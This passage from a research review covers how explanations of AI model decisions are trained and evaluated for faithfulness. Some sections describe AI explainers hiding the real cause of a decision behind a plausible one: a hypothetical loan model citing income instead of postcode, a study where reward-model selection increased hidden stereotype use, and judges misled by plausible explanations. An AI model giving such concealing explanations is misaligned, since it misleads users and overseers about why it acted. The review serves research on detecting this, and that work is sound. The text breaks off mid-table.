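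The researchers therefore trained a flow model to produce the rewards instead. A flow model learns to turn random numbers into samples that resemble its training data, as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Here each sample is a set of scores, one for each possible decision, based on the situation and the explanation. The scores vary slightly with the random numbers, and the reward is the average score of the true decision. Because the flow model learns from many explanations and all three readers, one reader's mistake has less influence. The researchers also trained it only on cases where the reader had picked the true decision.

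In the egg-roll case, the flow model gave the correct answer the highest score. It did so for about 80 percent of the sound explanations that readers had misjudged, but for only about 5 percent of the unsound ones, so it had not learned to favour the correct answer every time.

*Translate Policy to Language* also offers a proof that the flow model recovers the distribution of human judgements from the readers' noisy ones. It assumes that the readers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_r to human judgements, and that the flow starts from Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The error is then supposed to be at most

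ε + L√|A| · |σ − σ_r|,

where ε is the error in fitting the readers' scores, |A| is the number of possible decisions, and L limits how far the flow can stretch distances. If the two noise levels match, only ε remains.

However, the proof mistakenly treats the distance between the noisy and human distributions as zero, although a lemma in the same paper gives it as √|A| · σ_r. When the noise levels match, the flow reproduces its training distribution, including the noise. The case for the flow model therefore depends on the experiments.

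### What the reader's reward achieved

The main tests covered decisions by agents in the strategy game StarCraft II, professional exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and maths word problems from MathQA. GPT-4o read each explanation and tried to infer the decision. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Task | Flow model's rewards | Readers' rewards used directly | Imitating examples only | Best other method |
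|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 76.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 75.3 |
| MathQA | 80.4 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

Removing the flow model and using the readers' rewards directly lowered performance by 6.9 to 12.4 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 1.9 to 18.2 points is smallest over the closest competitor on MMLU and largest over plain imitation on StarCraft. The competitors included three ways of training on pairs of preferred and rejected explanations (PPO, DPO and KTO), two methods that train step-by-step reasoning, a publicly available reward model, and OpenAI's o3-mini without further training. On a fourth task, household chores in a simulated home, the method succeeded 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for o3-mini.

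The explanations also helped people identify the decision. On MathQA, 45 participants each reviewed three samples and identified it 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent with explanations from the better of two competing methods.

The explainer could still guess the hidden decision and state it outright. But when the researchers masked such statements before GPT-4o read the text, accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 points.

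In every trained method, the explainer still began by learning to imitate example explanations, which OpenAI's o1-mini had written after being told the true decision. Twelve people rated how well one could infer the decision from a sample of these explanations, but their ratings don't measure faithfulness.

The exam and maths results are also weaker evidence about explanation than the StarCraft results. In the exam examples printed in the paper, the "decision" to be recovered is the correct answer to the question. An explainer can therefore raise its score by getting better at law or medicine, without learning anything about how a particular target model answers.

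### Leading the reader to the answer for the wrong reason

Suppose the bank's model refuses applicants from certain postcodes. An explainer rewarded when a reader correctly predicts the model's decisions may learn to predict refusals from those postcodes. But the reader may find irregular income a more convincing reason for refusing a loan. The explainer would then earn the most reward by using the postcode to predict the refusal but giving income as the reason, so the reader would predict the decision correctly but be misled about its cause.

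*Translate Policy to Language* claims "functional" faithfulness because its explanations let a reader reproduce the target's outputs. This hypothetical explainer would be fully faithful in that sense, but it would still give the illustrator the wrong reason.

Rewards based only on text appear to encourage such concealment. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. They measured the profession's effect by replacing it with a neutral word such as "person". When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the effect on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of responses that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. The reward model penalised open violations of the instruction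 but could not detect hidden ones.

A reader may also ignore the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the reader used it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model that saw neither explanations nor any of the target's predictions still scored above 0.7 at predicting the target on several datasets.

Modelling human readers more closely would not solve this. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains small networks to predict what people decide after reading a text and an explanation, and uses the networks' predictions as the reward. People disagreed so much that always predicting the majority's choice would match only 72.9 percent of individual decisions. Such a reward better reflects how people will react to an explanation, but people can't see what caused the target's output either.

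### Asking the reader about a changed input

A harder task is to predict the target's output on a counterfactual input, such as the illustrator's application with a different postcode. If the explanation attributes the original refusal to her income, a reader will expect another refusal, and the explanation receives no reward if the target approves the loan instead.

Hase and Potts (2026) trained models this way in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They studied the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so their results do not directly concern post-hoc explanations. The same signal can train either one.

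In one experiment, researchers added a cue to a two-option question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They ran the target model with and without the cue. A reader model received the original question and the target's reasoning and answer, then predicted the target's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the target rewrote its reasoning until the reader predicted correctly, for up to ten attempts. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. The target's actual answer without the cue served as the label, so nobody had to write a correct explanation.

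They scored the results with the geometric mean

G = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed).

A model that always or never attributed its answers to the cue would score 0. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the reader detected 87 percent of influential cues, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent.

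Hase and Potts also used a second reader that saw the target's answer but not its reasoning. That reader's score on the cued questions stayed about the same after training, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from the target becoming easier to predict. In one example after training, the target gave reasons why eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would answer otherwise to match the user's opinion.

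The gains in prediction were much smaller, about 2 points, for more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four datasets, the reader without the reasoning also improved, because the target's answers had become more consistent rather than because of the explanations.

The gains from training carried over to cues the model had not seen, and a smaller model trained on one set of questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets. The gains hardly carried over to cues against an answer, for which the score rose only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cues and general changes.

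### Training on the results of experiments

Developers can also train the explainer without a reader, by teaching it to state the result of an experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

The first kind of question was how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. The labels came from running the target with and without the hint. The second was how the target's output would change if some of its activations were replaced with those from a different sentence. For example, the researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those for "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed from "France" to "Italy". The third was which inputs activate a given direction in the target's activations.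 The labels for these questions came from an existing collection of automatically generated descriptions.

The table shows how often different explainers gave the exact result for the target model Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made the largest difference. The explainers in the first two rows had the same kind of training, so the gap between them suggests that a model also has some privileged access to its own workings. But the explainer may only need to resemble the target. In the third task, Llama 3 8B described the directions inside the closely related Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse.

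This training needed little data. Trained on 0.8 percent of the available directions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final performance, depending on the measure. It also generalised from single directions to whole activations, where its descriptions beat a baseline that copied the description of the most similar training example. The labels for this task contained errors, and by one measure the trained explainer's descriptions were slightly better than them.

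All these labels cover narrow questions, and an explainer that answers them correctly may still leave out the cause when asked for a general explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* found this problem in models that had learned to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their decision. When asked to explain the decision, they still often gave generic explanations and claimed that the phrase had no effect, so the researchers had to reward the explanations directly.

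### When the labels go out of date

Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a separate copy to explain it. Training a model to explain itself changes the behaviour that its labels describe. For example, a label might record that removing a hint changes the answer from A to B, but after training the model answers B with or without the hint.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to explain its behaviour would describe its old or new behaviour after that behaviour changed. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed labels describing its behaviour before training, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers, but its behaviour still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fit the new behaviour better 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements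 and 63 percent for refusals, although no label had described the new behaviour. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and described its old behaviour better than its current behaviour.

The labels had to stay roughly compatible with what the model was doing. When the researchers corrupted a share of the labels at random throughout training, explanations tracked current behaviour if at least 70 percent of the labels were right, and collapsed at 60 percent or below. This threshold isn't general, because labels taken entirely from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Qwen's in only 53 percent of cases, yet Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. An experiment with different learning rates also gave evidence that compatibility isn't the full explanation.

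The effect extended to behaviour the model learned during the same training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to questions in a made-up language, without any explanations. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5 percent of those questions, and for 79.8 percent of similar ones it had never seen. Developers may therefore not need new labels every time they change a model. However, each model in these experiments learned to explain only one type of cue.

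### Design choices that make concealment harder

Using changed inputs helps guard against explanations that lead the reader to the right answer for the wrong reason. Penalising false claims of influence as heavily as omissions also helps. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives a reward of 1 when the explanation mentions an inserted phrase that changed the decision, or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The training data contain equal numbers of both cases, so always mentioning the phrase gets the same average reward as never mentioning it. Training also made the explanations shorter, so they may leave out context that a reader needs.

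In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to a final line in which the model states what its answer relied on. They asked each question once with a suggested answer and four times without it. If the model adopted the suggestion but gave that answer at most once without it, they labelled the suggestion influential. If it gave the answer at least three times anyway, they labelled the suggestion non-influential. They then rewrote only the final line to match the label and trained the model on the result.

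Training raised the average of Qwen3-8B's success rates at reporting influential suggestions and at leaving out the others from 0.49 to 0.86, where chance is 0.50. With shuffled labels, the average stayed at 0.50, so the model had learned more than the format of the statement. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, where a reader can't tell whether the suggestion mattered, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.77. Eleven leading models without this training scored at most 0.66.

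Training has to target the text that people will read. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning instead, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final line.

It also helps to generate the explanation and the behaviour separately, so that neither can copy the other. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model state a rule for handling a type of request and, separately, respond to such requests. They rewarded rules that fit the responses. After training, an outside model that read the rules predicted refusals correctly 92 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. The same reward can change the responses to fit the rules, which made the model safer in another experiment. A bank that wants to explain its existing model should train only the explanations and check that the model's decisions stay the same.

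When a reward model judges an explanation's text, developers can also give it the result of an experiment. Ferreira and colleagues included in their reward model's input whether the answer changed without the forbidden information. This reduced misleading explanations in their two test settings.

None of these measures helps with a cause that nobody thought to test, and training on too few causes can make a model worse at reporting others. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its score for reporting when it had relied on the output of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four types of information raised that score to 0.84 and also improved reports about some types that were not in the training data. It made almost no difference to reports about notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For high-stakes decisions,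 Zhou and colleagues recommend running the model again without each piece of information, regardless of the explanation it gives.

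## Comparing with human-written explanations and asking for ratings

Two older ways to judge an explanation are to compare it with one a person wrote for the same case, and to ask people or a language model to rate it. Both are still common, partly because they need only text. This also means that neither uses evidence of what caused the target model's output.

### How human explanations become references

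For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled a contradiction. A crowdworker on Amazon Mechanical Turk explained: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

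Workers saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. Software blocked explanations that had fewer than three words or copied one of the sentences. Each training pair got one explanation, and each validation or test pair got three. The researchers had workers redo the 11 percent that followed empty templates, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." The researchers also graded 1,000 examples themselves and found that about 10 percent of the explanations were wrong, and about 20 percent where the second sentence followed from the first. Workers often gave only part of the reason.

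The workers were explaining why the label was right. They were not explaining why a model had chosen it, and no model took part.

Researchers then score a generated explanation by its resemblance to the worker's. The usual measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the generated text that also occur in the reference, and b lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE and METEOR also count shared words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it gives credit for synonyms.

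### A faithful explanation that scores zero

Suppose a target model labels the stick pair correctly without using the first sentence, because it has learned that "empty-handed" usually signals a contradiction. Real models can take such shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair and still got 67 percent of the labels right, helped by words such as "nobody", which mostly appear in contradictions.

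Two explainers now describe the model's decision. The table compares their explanations with the worker's, counting "empty-handed" as one word.

| Explanation | Matching runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a stick implies using hands so the adult is not empty-handed. | 9 of 12, 7 of 11, 5 of 10, 3 of 9 | 53 |
| The second sentence contains empty-handed, a word common in contradictions. | 2 of 10, 0 of 9, 0 of 8, 0 of 7 | 0 |

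The explanation that scores 53 describes a comparison the model never made, while the one that scores 0 is faithful. The score is exactly 0 partly because BLEU was computed on a single sentence, whereas researchers normally compute it over a whole test set. But a measure based on meaning would probably also rank the faithful explanation lower, because its meaning differs from that of the worker's explanation. Collecting more human explanations would help only if a worker happened to guess the shortcut.

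### Whether people's reasons match the model's

This would matter less if models usually relied on the things people mention. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, tested whether they do, using ANLI, a harder dataset of sentence pairs. Its annotators tried to write sentences that would fool a model. When they succeeded, they explained why the correct label was right and why they thought the model got it wrong, so their explanations were at least partly about the model.

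The researchers worked out which words each explanation treated as important and compared them with the words that most influenced the model's output according to Integrated Gradients. In the most careful version, three of the researchers read 60 explanations and marked the words they thought the writer considered important. They measured the correlation between these marks and the Integrated Gradients scores, and corrected it for the correlation that an explanation of some other example would give, so a result of 0 means the human explanation matched the model no better than an unrelated one.

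| Model | Base version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The human explanations carried some information about what these models used, but far too little to serve as references. When the researchers counted the words that the explanation shared with the input, the best result fell to 0.21. The large version of each model was more accurate on ANLI than the base version but matched people's reasons less well. Across the models, accuracy was not significantly related to how well they matched people's reasons once the researchers left out a very simple model that ignored word order and did badly on both.

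Annotators explained only wrong predictions, and people may do better at explaining a model's correct answers. Integrated Gradients is also a proxy, and its result for the diabetic patient's body mass index differed from SHAP's, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in Integrated Gradients. The models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how closely today's language models match people's reasons.

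Human explanations can be poor even as explanations of the label. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, had three raters check human explanations from e-SNLI and from ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. On average, the raters found a valid line of reasoning in 77 percent of the e-SNLI explanations and 49 percent of those from ECQA. Carton and colleagues, cited in the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), found that human explanations in several datasets seemed to omit some of what was needed to explain the judgement.

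### Whether similarity scores agree with readers

Camburu and colleagues' results cast doubt on using a similarity score as an inexpensive estimate of how good people would find an explanation. Their model's explanations had a BLEU score of 22.40 against two of the workers' explanations, and a third worker's explanations scored 22.51, so by this measure the model wrote about as well as a person. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for 80 pairs that it had labelled correctly, they judged only 35 percent of the explanations correct, and they concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task.

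Two later versions of the model scored 24.14 and 27.58, and the share of correct explanations rose to 50 and 64 percent. BLEU did rank the three models correctly, but it didn't show how bad their explanations were.

Larger comparisons have found weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021) compared the two on 3,566 generated explanations for tasks that involve images. BERTScore and METEOR correlated best with the ratings, but never above 0.293. On the dataset with the most complex explanations, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings.

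The scores seem to reflect mainly the quality of the language. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore matched human judgments of grammar well, but not human judgments of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), one model added details that were in neither the image nor the text, and its BERTScore and METEOR scores did not reflect this. For such reasons, researchers who use e-SNLI often compare 50 to 100 explanations with the human ones by hand, according to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023).

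### What raters are asked and how far they agree

There is no standard set of questions for raters. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) lists more than two dozen qualities that researchers have looked for in explanations, including clarity, persuasiveness, plausibility and faithfulness. Three formats are common:

- Kunz and colleagues used yes-or-no questions. They asked whether an explanation was well formed, supported the label, was factually correct, gave a valid line of reasoning and added new information.
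- *Rule2Text* (2025) used scales from 1 to 5 with a description at each end, such as "very unclear" and "very clear".
- In *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022), three annotators chose the better of two explanations, which the researchers had shuffled so that their order gave nothing away.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha:

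α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is how much the raters disagreed and D_e is how much they would disagree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives about 0. A common rule is to draw no conclusions, even tentative ones, below 0.67.

Alpha depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose two raters give yes-or-no answers about ten explanations and disagree on two. Alpha is 0.62 if half of their 20 answers are "yes", but −0.06 if 18 are, because two people who almost always say "yes" would agree that often by chance. A report should therefore give the share of each answer alongside alpha.

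Lopsided answers don't explain every low alpha. Kunz and colleagues asked people familiar with the task whether e-SNLI explanations gave valid reasoning. Alpha was 0.65 for one model's explanations and −0.06 for the human ones, which are meant to serve as references, although the shares of "yes" answers were not very different (67 and 77 percent).

### Why raters can judge only plausibility

Suppose two banks use different models, and both models refuse the illustrator's application, the first because of her debts and the second because of her postcode. For each bank, a rater sees her application, the word "refuse" and an explanation that attributes the refusal to her debts. The explanation is faithful only to the first model, but the rater has no basis for rating it differently for the two banks because the material is identical.

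Neither more expertise in lending nor a more direct question would help. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021) describes a study in which two medical postgraduates compared explanations of answers to medical questions. One criterion was whether an explanation accurately described the "true machinery" behind the model's prediction. The raters saw the question, the options, the correct answer, the predictions and the explanations, but nothing about how the models worked. They agreed moderately well, probably because they had learned the same medicine and had similar ideas of a good reason.

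People fill this gap with assumptions. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that they project their own beliefs onto an AI system, as they would onto a person, and its experimental results fit that account. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, argue that readers complete a partial explanation from their own understanding of language. They cite experiments in which even highlighting random words increased people's trust in a model's predictions. Participants' failure to notice hallucinations in the search-and-rescue study also fits this pattern.

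Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, show that the explanations people rate highest can be based on made-up information. They had a language model explain film recommendations from prompts with different contents, and 216 people rated the results on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." The best-rated explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5 and came from a prompt that contained nothing about the viewer's history or how the recommender worked, so the language model made up the viewer's preferences. Only one of the five prompts whose explanations people rated contained the recommender's actual path from the viewer to the film, and its explanations had the lowest average, at 3.12.

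Length may account for some of this. The path-based explanations were about one sentence long, and people gave higher ratings to longer texts and to texts that were harder to read. Participants were also rating recommendations made for someone else, and they might have noticed invented preferences if the recommendations had been for them. They rated transparency higher when the prompt had asked for it, although neither prompt that did so described the recommender. Agreement among participants was very low, with an alpha between 0.04 and 0.11.

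### Language models as judges

Language models can rate thousands of explanations cheaply. But a model that sees only the input, the output and the explanation has the same information as a human rater, however capable it is. Wardatzky and colleagues asked 14 language models to rate the film explanations. Like people, the models put the explanations based on the actual path last among the five kinds that people had rated. They also preferred long, difficult text at least as strongly as people did. When the researchers repeated the ratings with slightly randomised output, eight of the models gave identical answers less than half the time.

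An explanation can also change what a judge thinks of the output. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. Each judge saw the image and the answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting it. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with an ordinary one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

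Judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6 percent instead of 23.3. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers used two measures:

c = ½[z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)] and d′ = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right),

where R_wrong and R_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means a more lenient judge, and a higher d′ means a judge who is better at telling right from wrong. Ordinary explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average and made no clear difference to d′. They made judges more lenient without making them more discerning.

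The content of the explanation mattered, since generic filler made judges slightly stricter and an explanation from another question made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the effect in the main test, but Luna did not on a second dataset. Warning the judges or having them solve the question first helped only a little, and inconsistently. Cai and colleagues had the judges grade answers, not explanations, but the same problem could arise when someone asks a judge whether an output and its explanation are both sound.

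Judges make mistakes even when everything they need is in the text. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models as judges of step-by-step solutions to maths problems, using "faithfulness" to mean that the steps were valid and complete. After the researchers deleted 70 percent of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The judges also reported an error in 40 to 55 percent of flawless solutions. Newer models may do better, since the evidence is in the text.

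Researchers often check a judge by measuring how well it agrees with experts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), language models judged whether passages from human rights cases were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome. Most reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and that estimate was unreliable because it came from 30 documents. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tests judges against experts' labels of which reasoning traces are unfaithful. Experts can catch visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that leads to a different answer from the one given, but a judge that matches their labels may miss the same cases they do.

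Asking a judge to justify its score adds another explanation that nobody has checked. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that several studies examined whether judges' justifications were coherent or stable, but not whether they were faithful. It also lists judges' known biases, including favouring majority opinions and giving weight to irrelevant details.

### What ratings are good for

An explanation is useful only if its reader understands it. If the illustrator can't follow the bank's letter, however faithful it is, her saying so is better evidence of the problem than any measurement of the model. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) argues for keeping human raters because explanations serve human goals. Ratings are the right measure of clarity, tone and satisfaction. They are most informative when the competing texts give the same reasons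 in different words, because then a text can't be rated higher for giving a more appealing but false reason.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on the people using it, but their opinion is a weak measure of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines utility as whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, so measuring it requires giving people a task. In the search-and-rescue study, people predicted the agents' behaviour better with one kind of explanation but didn't prefer it. Kunz and colleagues found a similar mismatch when a model used the explanations. Raters saw valid reasoning in 29 percent of one system's ECQA explanations and 11 percent of another's, but a classifier trained to use them answered 46 and 47 percent of the questions correctly, respectively. Similarity to human explanations didn't predict the classifier's accuracy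 either. These results support the proposal by Hase and colleagues to test whether explanations help an observer predict the model's output.

Questions should ask only for what the rater can know. For the bank, they might look like this:

| Question | What the answers measure |
|---|---|
| Which of these two letters is easier to follow? | Clarity |
| Does every fact in the letter appear in the application? | Accuracy about the input, if the rater has the application |
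| If this were the bank's reason, would it justify a refusal? | Plausibility |
| What would you change before applying again? | What the reader took from the letter |
| Does the letter give the model's real reason? | Plausibility again, under a misleading name |

Raters should resemble the intended readers and shouldn't know which system wrote which text. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend testing the questions in advance, since raters hardly agree on some of them. They also suggest using larger language models to shorten a long list of explanations before people rate those that remain, and checking the facts separately.

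The bank could then report that 31 of 40 applicants found one letter clearer than another, along with the wording of the question and the agreement between raters, but this would not show that the clearer letter explains the model better. As a control, the bank could include some letters by an explainer that was given only the application and the word "refuse". If raters like those letters just as much, their ratings give the bank no reason to think the other letters contain any information about its model.

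## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

An explanation that contains information about the target model should help someone predict what the model will do. A simulatability test measures how much it helps, by having a predictor guess the target model's outputs without the explanation and then with it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose a predictor reads 100 of the bank's loan applications and guesses whether the model approved or refused each one. A guess is right if it matches the model's output. The predictor gets 72 right from the applications alone and 90 right with the explanations, so the gain in accuracy is 0.18. Developers who reward an explainer when a reader predicts correctly are using the same test to train it.

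### Explanations that give away the output

An explanation can raise this score just by stating the output, as in "The model refused the loan". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) called this leakage and proposed a correction.

They showed the predictor the explanation without the input. If it could still identify the output, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for the leaking explanations (G₁) and the others (G₀), and averaged the two:

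LAS = ½(G₁ + G₀).

The bank's 100 explanations might divide like this:

| Explanations | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | 0.18 |

The adjusted score is ½(0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075. The explanations that didn't reveal the decision made the predictor slightly worse, which can't be seen from the overall gain of 0.18.

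Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in real systems. They trained a small language model as the predictor and tested it on commonsense questions and on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. With one system's explanations, the predictor correctly identified 94 percent of the outputs for sentence pairs, yet the adjusted score was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the output tended to mislead it. The best system scored 6.7 points on sentence pairs, compared with 4.3 for human explanations of human answers, a difference within the margin of error. On commonsense questions it scored 10.3, compared with 14.7 for human explanations. BLEU did not correlate with these scores.

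Explainers that argued for a particular output scored higher than those that saw only the input. *Translate Policy to Language* hid the decision from the explainer to prevent leakage, but these results suggest that correcting for leakage afterwards can also work.

The correction is rough, however. Leakage is not a fault in itself, because a good reason often points to the output, as "her debts are too high for her to repay" does. Human explanations leaked about 85 percent of the time on commonsense questions and 97 percent on sentence pairs. For the sentence pairs, the formula gives the 3 percent of explanations that did not leak as much weight as the 97 percent that did. The predictor also misses some leaks. Three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 examples and found 428 leaking explanations, 87 of which the predictor had missed.

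Crowdworkers also rated some of the explanations. Their ratings had no clear relation to the adjusted score, and leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. People may therefore prefer explanations that make the output obvious, whether or not they add anything else.

### Asking about a different input

Leakage is less of a problem if the predictor has to predict the model's output for a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) called this counterfactual simulatability. In its example, a model is asked whether eagles can fly, answers "yes", and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

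They proposed two measures. Precision is the share of predictions that turn out to be right:

precision = correct predictions / changed inputs for which the explanation implies an output.

If someone tests an explanation with ten new questions, the explanation implies an answer to six of them, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. The other four questions don't count.

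Generality is how varied those inputs are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of such inputs.

The explanation "all birds can fly" implies answers to questions about sparrows, penguins and ostriches, while "eagles can fly" implies little about anything but eagles. An explainer could score well on precision by writing only narrow explanations, so a tester also needs to measure how broadly the explanations apply.

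Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that required several facts, then had language models write up to ten new questions for each explanation. People predicted the model's answers to the new questions from the explanation, using their own general knowledge only where it left something out. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. For comparison, people also explained their own answers and then answered new questions, and the precision of their explanations was 91.5 percent.

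A sensible explanation can mislead. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is not common. It then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

To check the test itself, the researchers had a model write explanations for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the test can at least detect explanations this bad.

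When the researchers compared four explanations of the same answer, precision had almost no correlation with people's plausibility ratings (0.012). Different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so disagreement among raters can't account for the result. Noise in precision may account for some of it, since each explanation had only a few test questions. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that the explanation readers like best is the most informative about the model. Precision also had almost no correlation with generality, so explanations with wider implications were neither more nor less reliable.

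Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. A precision of 80 percent could therefore include many correct predictions that people would have made anyway.

### Earlier evidence that explanations did not help

ALMANACS, a benchmark from 2023, did include a comparison with no explanation. Language models answered yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios on twelve safety-related topics, such as ethical reasoning, and another language model predicted their answers. Its developers first checked that the predictor could use a good explanation by giving it some they knew to be correct, which improved its predictions. But none of the explanation methods they tested consistently gave better predictions than no explanation. The models were small by current standards, so this result is mainly of historical interest. The design is still good,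 because the check rules out the possibility that the predictor couldn't use correct explanations.

### How much self-explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations clearly helped predict the behaviour of newer models. The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of inputs. The inputs came from seven datasets and covered questions such as whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would leave, or which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Except in the car dilemmas, both inputs in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features.

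In both conditions, the researchers gave the predictor the original input, the target model's answer to it and the changed input. In one condition, they also gave it the target's explanation of its original answer. They used five language models as predictors and averaged the results.

A gain of six points is easier to achieve from a starting point of 50 percent than from 90, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

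score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, which means the explanations reduced the predictor's errors by 30 percent. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11 to 37 percent. The table gives five of the 18.

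| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
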